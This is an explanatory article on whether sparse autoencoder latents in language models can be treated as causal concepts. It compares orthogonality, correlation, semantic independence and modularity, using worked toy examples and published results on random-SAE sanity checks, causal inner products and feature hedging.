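# Can sparse autoencoder latents be trusted as causal concepts? Orthogonality, semantic independence and modularity

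## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what would make it a causal concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. It takes the larger network's internal activity at one point, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and rebuilds that list using only a few of its thousands or millions of units, called latents. Many latents activate on texts that share something nameable, such as the past tense or a positive sentiment. Researchers name each of these latents after what its texts share, and use the names to explain what the network is doing or to edit it. Researchers have applied the method at scale. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*,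 released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A name like "past tense" describes the texts on which a latent fires, but it also suggests that the latent is a separate part of the model with its own function. Turning it up or down would then change the tense of the output and leave the rest alone. A list of the texts on which the latent fires cannot show whether this causal claim is true.

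### Superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one activation vector per token at each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model common in SAE research, that vector has 2,304 entries. SAEs are needed because these entries don't each track one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that single units that track one thing cleanly seem to be rare in large language models. Many units respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

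Their explanation starts from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. A space of N dimensions has room for at most N mutually orthogonal directions (at right angles, with a cosine of zero between them). A network can represent more than N concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Reading along one direction then also picks up a little of every overlapping concept. This interference is small when most concepts are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five inputs in two dimensions. When the inputs were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 90% of the time,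 it kept all five, spread out as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single number equal to the first minus the second. A decoder that reads positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently on 5% of inputs, this happens on one input in 400, and the decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each concept. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are.

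The number of directions that fit in a space with all pairwise cosines below some small threshold grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. By the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues give as √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))), at least one pair among d directions in m dimensions must have a cosine at least that large, positive or negative. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is also about 0.02. We should therefore expect directions in such a space to be nearly orthogonal even if they mean nothing.

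### What the autoencoder computes

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. An SAE does this with two linear maps and a rule that enforces sparsity. In a notation close to that of Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, with x for the activation vector:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

e = x − x̂

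The code z has one entry per latent. It has far more entries than x, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it fires. Together, the columns make up the dictionary. The error e is the part of x that the reconstruction misses.

Training adjusts W, D and the two bias vectors to make the squared length of e small. The sparsity comes from σ. In the older design, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of z. Gao and colleagues prefer TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, because the L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking every positive activation toward zero. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025)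 shows that a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary and a TopK latent fires within a wedge of directions, so a concept whose activations form some other shape may have no matching latent. Both designs are trained for accurate, sparse reconstruction, and neither loss includes a term for human concepts or for the model's output.

In a toy example with two dimensions and three latents, the decoder directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder W has the same three vectors as its rows, every entry of b is −0.5, and b′ is zero. For x = (3, 2), Wx + b is (2.5, 1.5, −3.9), and the ReLU gives z = (2.5, 1.5, 0). The reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5), and the error is (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for the error plus 0.4 for the penalty. TopK with k = 1 and no bias would keep only the first latent, at 3, and lose the second coordinate.

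In real models, the reconstruction error matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An explanation of GPT-4 based only on those latents would leave out a good deal that GPT-4 uses.

Suppose someone has labelled the first toy latent "past tense" and the second "positive sentiment". Calling the first one "the past-tense latent" conflates its activation, its decoder direction and its label. The activation (2.5 here) is a number that changes from token to token. The decoder direction is fixed once training ends. The label is a person's or another model's interpretation of the texts on which the activation is high, and it can be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".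 The label "stop" scored well because it covers every case in which the unit fires, although it also covers many in which the unit does not.

A label based on the inputs that activate a latent may also be a poor guide to the latent's effect on outputs. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, describe a latent that fires on passages about aquariums and is labelled "Aquarium capacity or fish population size". When they switched off the latent for the name Mike in a maths problem and activated this one instead, the model wrote about Aquaman.

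### Ablation and steering

That swap combines the two standard interventions on a latent, ablation and steering. Ablation sets the latent to zero or to its average value, while steering raises it or adds its decoder direction to the activation. In both cases, researchers measure how the model's output changes. Gao and colleagues ablated latents one at a time to see whether each affected many of the model's next-token scores or only a few. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, steer by setting a latent to a multiple of the largest activation it reached on their training data. They decode the altered code and then add the reconstruction error back, so that any change in the output comes from the steering alone.

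With the error restored, the whole procedure reduces to one line. Changing latent i from zᵢ to a new value zᵢ′ gives the network the activation

x̃ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

and the later layers run on from there. The label does not appear in the formula. The intervention pushes the activation along the decoder direction, and everything that the later layers do with that direction follows, whether or not it fits the name.

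Ablating the toy past-tense latent moves x from (3, 2) to (0.5, 2). For steering, suppose the sentiment latent's largest activation is 4 and we set the latent to 5 times that, the main setting of Mueller and colleagues. The latent rises from 1.5 to 20, and x moves from (3, 2) to (3, 20.5), nearly six times its original length. The experimenter chooses the steering strength. Miller and colleagues tried insertion values from 10 to 500 before settling on 200, though the model's accuracy on the maths problems varied by no more than six percentage points across that range.

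### Four relations that are easy to confuse

Saying that the past-tense latent and the positive-sentiment latent are "independent" could mean at least four things.

Independence between latents could mean that their decoder directions are orthogonal. This is a property of the SAE's weights, so one can check it without running text through the model. It is less informative than it looks, partly because concepts with overlapping directions may still be perfectly readable. For example, if the network writes tense along (1, 0) and sentiment along (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between them is 0.6, but the dot product with (1, −0.75) recovers the tense exactly and excludes the sentiment. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses "cat" and "happy" to make the same point, that a clean readout depends on each probe vector being orthogonal to the other concept's direction.

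The cosine between two directions also depends on the inner product used to compute it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that concept pairs such as male–female and English–French are orthogonal under what Park and colleagues call a causal inner product, which adjusts for the covariance of the representation space (*When Language Representations Interact*, 2026). For example, if two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the cosine between their axes is 0 by the ordinary measure and −0.5 by the adjusted one. Researchers usually compute cosines between SAE decoder directions the ordinary way, so a cosine of zero does not show that two directions are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

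"Independent" could also mean that the two activations are uncorrelated, which depends on the text as much as on the weights. Suppose one latent fires at full strength exactly when a sentence is in the past tense, and the other exactly when it is positive. If 100 sentences are split evenly among the four combinations, the correlation between the latents is zero. But in 100 hotel reviews, happy guests might look back ("we loved it") while unhappy ones complain in the present, so that 40 reviews are past and positive, 40 are neither, and 10 fall into each mixed combination. The correlation is then 0.6, though neither the model nor the SAE has changed. Low correlation is therefore weak evidence for anything causal. Mueller and colleagues deliberately oversample certain combinations to set the correlation between two concepts in their training text.

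Semantic independence is a relation between concepts and doesn't depend on any network. Two concepts are semantically independent when either can vary while the other stays fixed and neither entails the other. Tense and sentiment are independent, in the hotel reviews as elsewhere, because "the room was lovely", "the room is lovely", "the room was dreadful" and "the room is dreadful" are all good sentences. "Dog" and "animal" are not independent, because every dog is an animal. Park and colleagues use a closely related notion, causal separability, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates as the requirement that an output be well defined for every combination of the two values. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses the image of a set of sliders that can be moved to any combination of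 positions.

Modularity, the relation that concerns causes, means that changing one component leaves the workings and effects of the others unaltered. The idea comes from causal inference, where a structural causal model represents each variable as a function of its direct causes plus some noise, and an intervention replaces one of those functions while the rest stay the same. The Independent Causal Mechanisms principle extends this into a claim about the world. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states it as the claim that the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". In its example, Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, and so different joint statistics of altitude and temperature, but altitude affects temperature in roughly the same way in both. *Towards Error Centric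 Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats modularity as part of what a structural causal model means and the principle as a further conjecture about nature. Neither can be assumed for a trained network, so someone has to show that its latents behave as modules.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) warns that "independent" in the principle's name does not refer to statistical independence of variables. For example, altitude and temperature are strongly correlated, but the mechanism linking them is still autonomous. For the two latents, modularity would mean that a given increase in the past-tense latent shifts the output toward "was" and "went" by the same amount whether the sentiment latent is at 0 or 4.

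Latents that are modular in this sense have effects that do not interact, but each can still affect several concepts, as Mueller and colleagues point out. The sentiment latent could by itself push the output toward the past tense, say because later layers treat a component of its decoder direction as tense, while the past-tense latent works exactly as before. Ridgeway and Mozer used "modularity" differently, to mean that each latent responds to one underlying factor. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) sets their terms beside the more common ones.

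### Conditions for a causal concept

That property is half of what a one-to-one match between latents and concepts requires. Each latent must represent only one concept, and each concept must be represented by only one latent. Either can hold without the other. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) scores them separately, as disentanglement and completeness. Both scores start from a table of how much each latent contributes to predicting each concept. They use entropy to measure how spread out a row or column of that table is, and range from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect).

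Suppose there are three latents and two concepts, tense and sentiment. If the first two latents contribute equally to predicting tense and the third alone predicts sentiment, each latent predicts only one concept, so all three have a disentanglement of 1. Completeness for tense is only 0.37, because two latents share the prediction. If a single latent does all the predicting for both concepts, completeness is 1 for each concept, but that latent's disentanglement is 0. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a high score on either measure. For example, two latents that held the sum and the difference of tense and sentiment would together predict both concepts exactly, but each would score 0 on disentanglement.

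All of this can be true of a latent that the model never uses. For a latent to be a causal concept, intervening on it must also change that concept and little else. The degree to which this holds is usually called selectivity, which compares the size of the effect on the target concept with the effects on all the others. Shi and colleagues rank claims about concepts by level of evidence. Decoding a concept from the activations is near the bottom of their scale. Recovering its direction supports a stronger claim, but neither result establishes how the network uses the direction. Establishing that requires an intervention that changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. A still higher level requires an account that can predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to. An attribution score estimates a latent's contribution, usually from gradients, without an intervention.

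"Little else" has to allow for the consequences of changing a causal concept. In the problem that Miller and colleagues altered, Mike writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. When they replaced Mike with Aquaman, the model still answered 624, which is correct because, as they note, the name is not a cause of the answer. If they had changed the three pages to four, the correct answer would have been 832, and a model that still answered 624 would have been wrong. A test of selectivity therefore has to specify beforehand which other concepts it will measure and which changes in them should follow from changing the target.

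## What does low correlation between latents show?

Measuring selectivity takes a separate intervention for each latent, and an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents. Comparing latents with each other takes much less compute, but a low correlation between two latents is only weak evidence that changing one will leave the other's concept unchanged. This is true of both measurements that "low correlation" can refer to.

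### Cosine and correlation

For decoder directions, the measurement is the cosine:

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

For activations, it is the correlation over a sample of tokens:

corr(zᵢ, zⱼ) = Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (sd(zᵢ) sd(zⱼ))

Two latents can have similar decoder directions even when their activations are almost uncorrelated, and the reverse is also possible. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might have similar decoder directions because later layers can use the two words in much the same way, but they would never fire on the same token, so their correlation would be slightly negative. Latents for the past tense and for fiction might have orthogonal directions and still fire together throughout a novel.

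### What chance delivers

Suppose we pick two unit vectors at random in d dimensions. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until one lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. The coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

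Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√2,304 = 1/48, or 0.02, in magnitude. About 95% of random pairs fall between −0.04 and 0.04. An SAE with 32 latents per dimension has 73,728 latents, which form 2.7 billion pairs. If its directions were random, even the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.13.

Training can't make an SAE's dictionary as a whole much more orthogonal than a random one, however well the SAE separates its concepts. The calculation behind the Welch bound also sets a minimum for the root-mean-square cosine over all pairs of directions. For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, that minimum is 0.0205, and random directions already reach 0.0208.

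High cosines are more informative than low ones. Chance can explain a cosine of 0.02, but a cosine of 0.5 is 24 standard deviations from the value expected by chance, so it needs another explanation.

### Splits, blends and hidden dependence

Correlations between activations have a similar weakness, because most latents are silent on most tokens. Take a concept that is present on 1% of tokens, and suppose that an SAE divides it among ten latents that never fire together, each covering a tenth of the cases. Each latent then fires on a share p = 0.001 of tokens. If it takes the value 1 when it fires, its variance is p(1 − p). The product of two such latents is always zero, so their covariance is 0 − p². The correlation is

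−p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p) ≈ −0.001

So ten pieces of one concept look almost like ten unrelated concepts in a table of correlations. Researchers call this spreading of one concept over several latents feature splitting. Even a million tokens of text would not reliably reveal it in a single pair, because two truly independent latents with this firing rate would fire together only once on average and would have a 37% chance of never doing so. Someone who already suspected that these ten belonged together could pool all 45 pairs, expect about 45 joint firings if the latents were independent, and notice that there were none. But the correlations don't show which ten to pool. Comparing each piece directly with the concept works better, since each has a correlation of 0.31 with the whole, but this requires labelled examples of the concept.

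Low correlation is also compatible with latents that each blend several concepts. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two independent concepts with equal variance, and define

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The covariance of u and v is (Var(s₁) − Var(s₂))/2, which is zero. Their directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, are also orthogonal. Two latents that held u and v would pass both tests, yet each would mix the two concepts equally. Any other rotation of the two axes would pass too.

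Sparsity can distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones. Suppose each concept has strength 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. When only s₁ is present, the original code has one active entry and an L1 penalty of 1. The rotated code has two active entries of 0.71, so its penalty is 1.41. (An SAE would need an extra latent for the negative values of v, but the total would be the same.) The rotated code has the lower penalty when both concepts are present, 1.41 against 2, but this happens on only 1% of tokens. On average, the penalty is 0.20 for the original code and 0.27 for the rotated one. The original code would lose this advantage if each concept were present on more than about 59% of tokens.

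The same example shows that uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. When u is 0, neither concept is present, so v is also 0. When u is 0.71, exactly one concept is present, and v is either 0.71 or −0.71. The value of u therefore determines the size of v but not its sign, and because the two signs are equally likely, the correlation is zero. Here the dependence arises because u and v are the wrong axes, and measuring correlation does not detect it.

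Even full statistical independence between two latents would not show that their causal effects are independent. Suppose a latent for negation and a latent for praise activate independently across a body of text. Later layers could still combine them, so that raising the praise latent makes the output warmer in "the food was good" and colder in "the food was not good". The effect of the praise latent would then depend on the negation latent, and measuring the two activations could not reveal this failure of modularity.

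### Autoencoders with random parts

Sparsity can pick out the right axes in a two-dimensional example, but an SAE has to find thousands of directions at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs could do this on artificial activations with known directions. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and switched each on independently, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and level of sparsity.

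When all the true directions were equally frequent, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token, and it matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. Plain TopK recovered 99.9%, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter limit on active latents. When some directions were far more frequent than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This was about as favourable a test as one could construct, because the true directions were sparse and statistically independent.

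Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version kept its random decoder directions throughout training. Another could adjust them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third kept its random encoder weights and learned only the firing thresholds and the decoder. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has found meaningful directions, these versions should do much worse than a fully trained SAE.

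The team used four tests. Variance explained measures reconstruction. The interpretability test had one language model describe each latent from the texts that activated it most strongly, and another use the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate it. The probing test took the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, from counterexamples, and measured how accurately it classified them, with 0.5 as chance. The editing test used RAVEL, a benchmark that replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the targeted attribute and success at leaving the others unchanged.

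These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token on average:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn evenly | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, directions drawn to match the activations' covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder held within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
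| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with the restricted decoder. The probing result bears most directly on orthogonality, because directions drawn uniformly at random are nearly orthogonal without any training. In an SAE with such directions, the best single latent still classified concepts almost as well as in a trained SAE. In JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a firing threshold for each latent, the scores were 0.702 and 0.704. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since some of the tens of thousands will track almost any concept by chance. So a latent can be nearly orthogonal to its neighbours and predict a concept well even if the SAE did not learn its direction.

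Across both models and three random seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper's abstract compares it with the best restricted version for each test, but no single version matched it on all of them. The results therefore do not show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

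The restricted decoder is also only partly random. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6, and training can turn that part in any perpendicular direction. Such a latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real concept direction, roughly 29 times the typical chance value. When the team raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves a perpendicular part of at most 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With the decoder fully frozen, the score was about 0.55. This suggests that the learned part of each direction matters for editing.

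A good editing score is weak evidence about any one latent, because a learned mask chooses which latents to swap, possibly many at once. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it fails completely on the target but leaves everything else alone. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, nearly all scores lay between 0.48 and 0.53. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for its trained counterpart. Similar scores in that range are poor evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs, and the numbers support that reading.

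### Rating distinctness by meaning

Decoder cosines can mislead in the other direction too. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) set out to list the distinct kinds of step that language models take when they reason in writing. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained very small TopK SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 latents, of which three could fire at once. Each latent became a category, and a language model gave it a description and a title, such as "Applying Known Formulas" or "Stating Intermediate Results".

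To check that the categories were distinct, the team computed the average and largest absolute cosine between decoder directions, taking low values as a sign of distinctness. The cosines were close to 1.0 in many SAEs, so they didn't help the team choose between SAEs. The team measured semantic distinctness instead. GPT-4.1-mini rated the similarity of each pair of categories from 0 to 10, based on their titles and descriptions. A pair counted as distinct if its rating was below 5, and the SAE's score was the share of distinct pairs. For example, 15 categories form 105 pairs, so 90 distinct pairs would give a score of 0.86.

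The ratings at least concern meaning, which a cosine does not, but they are noisy. Agreement between people and the language models that graded the categories was 0.45 to 0.52 overall, but much higher for well-defined categories. The judge is also given only the labels, so it would rate two latents with different descriptions as distinct even if they had the same effect on the model.

Venhoff and colleagues tested causal claims by training a new steering vector for each category, rather than using the ratings or the decoder directions. They note that SAEs find directions that explain variance, which need not be the directions that matter causally. They added the new vectors to a base model at points where its next token differed from that of a version trained to reason. In two pairs of models, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy on maths problems. With the category chosen at random,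 the figure dropped to between 20% and 28%, and with random vectors of the same length, the base model did worse than with no steering. The drop with random categories is good evidence that the categories have different effects, and getting this evidence required an intervention.

### The case for orthogonality

Under some conditions, a zero dot product does guarantee that an intervention is selective. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, prove this for the last step of a language model, where the final activation λ determines the probability of each possible next token y:

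P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. If the model represents male–female linearly, the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") point the same way. This shared direction, γ_W, is for reading: the dot product of λ with it shows which word of such a pair the model favours. A second direction, λ_W, is for writing: adding it to λ changes the concept. Now take another concept Z that is causally separable from W, as English versus French is from gender ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations). For any such pair,

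λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0

Adding any amount of λ_W therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

This zero is between a writing direction and a reading direction. The usual SAE cosine compares two decoder directions, which are both writing directions, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Suppose the model reads tense along (1, 0) and sentiment along (1, 1), and an SAE has decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The decoder directions are orthogonal, but raising the first latent by 1 raises both readings by 1. Changing tense alone would require adding a multiple of (1, −1), which is not the direction of either latent.

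Comparing two reading directions requires a choice of inner product, which training does not determine. Park and colleagues point out that one can multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A without changing any dot product between a γ and a λ. Every probability stays the same, but the angles among the γ vectors can change. For example, let γ_W be (1, 0) and γ_Z be (0, 1), and let A turn (a, b) into (a + b, b). Then γ_W stays the same and γ_Z becomes (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises the point by treating the idea that concepts are directions as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

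Park and colleagues use this freedom to define a causal inner product as one under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. The proof uses only the weaker condition that the two are uncorrelated. This leads to the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

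where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The assumption leaves as many free parameters as there are dimensions, and the team simply set them all to 1.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, though less so among the verb forms and among the language pairs. They also added the male–female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the". This changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king". Unlike the angles alone, this test directly supports the causal reading.

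The choice of inner product affected the results. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts orthogonal, which surprised the team. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers a reason: gradient descent can by itself favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. However, the contrast between common and uncommon words had high ordinary inner products with many separable concepts, and much lower causal ones. In Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, while the causal one still did. The proofs and tests concern the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, to future work.

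### Orthogonal concepts that are not independent

A causal inner product makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, but its definition also allows other pairs to be orthogonal. In the LLaMA-2 results, the directions for English–French and German–Spanish were nearly orthogonal, even though the two concepts are not causally separable since no word can be both French and Spanish. This follows if each language has its own vector and the four vectors are orthogonal. The product (French − English) · (Spanish − German) is then zero because no language appears in both differences.

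Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that nearly everything is orthogonal under this inner product. The formula amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding vectors have equal variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. In a high-dimensional space, whitened vectors behave much like random ones, which are nearly orthogonal. Using the original code, Golechha and colleagues found that joy was orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of about a hundred random objects each also came out orthogonal, as did concepts in an unembedding matrix that had never been trained. This is strong evidence against treating the zeros as meaningful. It is a weaker objection to the large values, such as those among the verb forms,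 because the cosine between random vectors in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a magnitude of about 0.016.

The clearest sign that orthogonality is not independence comes from concepts that entail one another. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory from contrasts such as male–female to categories such as "animal", and find that hierarchically related concepts are orthogonal in a particular sense. With ℓ for the vector of a category, the relation is

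ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal", but the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are not orthogonal to each other. If "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 1), the step is (0, 1) and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.71. Park, Choe and colleagues checked the theory on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) imposes the same relation when it builds a dictionary for images.

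Researchers dispute how much this reveals about language models. Golechha and colleagues illustrate their objection with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are all orthogonal. They label a, b and c "bleggs" and define a as a special kind of blegg, a "lant". If the vectors have length 1 and a category's vector is the average of its members', the dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and so is the dot product of "blegg" with itself. The "blegg" vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two, so an invented hierarchy satisfies the relation exactly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds a real and robust hierarchical geometry in language models, but traces it to how often words appear near one another in text and shows that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical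 Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the original method handles only single-token concepts, which excludes entities such as Babe Ruth.

Suppose the relation does hold inside an SAE, with one latent for "animal" and another for the step from "animal" to "mammal". Their decoder directions have a cosine of zero. But if 2% of tokens refer to animals and half of those to mammals, the correlation between the latents is 0.70, because the second never fires without the first. Ablating the animal latent on the word "dog" would leave the two latents at (0, 1), which would represent a mammal that is not an animal. No text in the training data would have produced this activation, and the orthogonality of the two directions does not indicate how later layers would process it.

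## Can one latent stand for several concepts?

One latent can stand for several concepts, and both parts of an SAE's training loss can favour this. The sparsity penalty favours merging concepts that often occur together. The reconstruction error favours mixing correlated concepts when the SAE has too few latents to represent each of them.

### Merging to save on sparsity

Suppose two concepts have orthogonal directions a and b, each of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE with one latent per concept needs two activations of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. A single latent with the decoder direction (a + b)/√2 can produce the same vector with one activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the single latent has the lower loss. TopK SAEs need no L1 penalty, but merging the two concepts still frees one of their k active latents for something else.

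Merging concepts doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty if they often occur apart. The rotated code from the previous section has a lower penalty than separate latents only if both concepts are present on more than about 41% of the tokens that contain either. An SAE with enough latents can avoid this trade-off by keeping a latent for each concept and adding a third for the combination.

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, warned that the L1 penalty could make SAEs learn common combinations of concepts instead of the individual concepts. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on artificial data that one can picture as coloured shapes. Each input combined one of two colours with one of two shapes, and all four combinations were equally common. A tiny network stored the colours in opposite directions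 along one axis of a plane and the shapes along the other. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "blue square". When colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the original directions. When the strengths varied independently, nearly all the SAEs still learned combinations. Penalising the cosines between decoder directions did not help, because the diagonals are at right angles to each other, as the axes are.

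This shows how the penalty works, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs miss real concepts. A reader of the post pointed out that when the strengths are equal, every data point lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural axes of the data. Anders agreed. Even if the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the L1 penalty averages 1.00 for the original directions and 0.94 for the diagonals, so the SAEs had found the code with the lower penalty.

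The team also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. On this data, the original directions have a lower average penalty (0.63) than the combinations (0.77). More SAEs found the original directions, but some still learned combinations, probably because training got stuck before it reached the best solution.

### Mixing concepts when latents are scarce

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe a kind of blending that requires only that the concepts are correlated and the SAE has too few latents. For example, an SAE might have a single latent, whose encoder and decoder use the same direction, for two orthogonal concepts. The main concept occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the minor one on another 10%. The minor concept never occurs alone.

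If the latent points exactly along the main concept, it perfectly reconstructs the 30% of inputs with only that concept but misses the minor concept on the 10% with both. The average squared error is 0.10. If the latent tilts towards the minor concept, so that its cosines with the two directions are 0.96 and 0.29, the error rises from 0 to 0.08 on the 30% but falls from 1 to 0.45 on the 10%. The average drops to 0.07. Chanin and colleagues used these frequencies and found that a blend of the two directions had the lowest loss, with or without an L1 penalty, an effect they call feature hedging.

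They also trained single-latent SAEs on a main concept that was present on 25% of tokens, and varied how a minor concept depended on it:

| How often the minor concept occurs | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20% of tokens, with or without the main concept | The main concept only |
| 20% with the main concept, never without it | The main concept plus some of the minor one |
| 20% with the main concept, 10% without it | The same blend under a weak L1 penalty, the main concept only under a strong one |
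| 10% with the main concept, 20% without it | The main concept minus some of the minor one |

A stronger L1 penalty helped only when the concepts were positively correlated and could each occur alone. In the last two cases, an SAE with two latents learned both concepts correctly.

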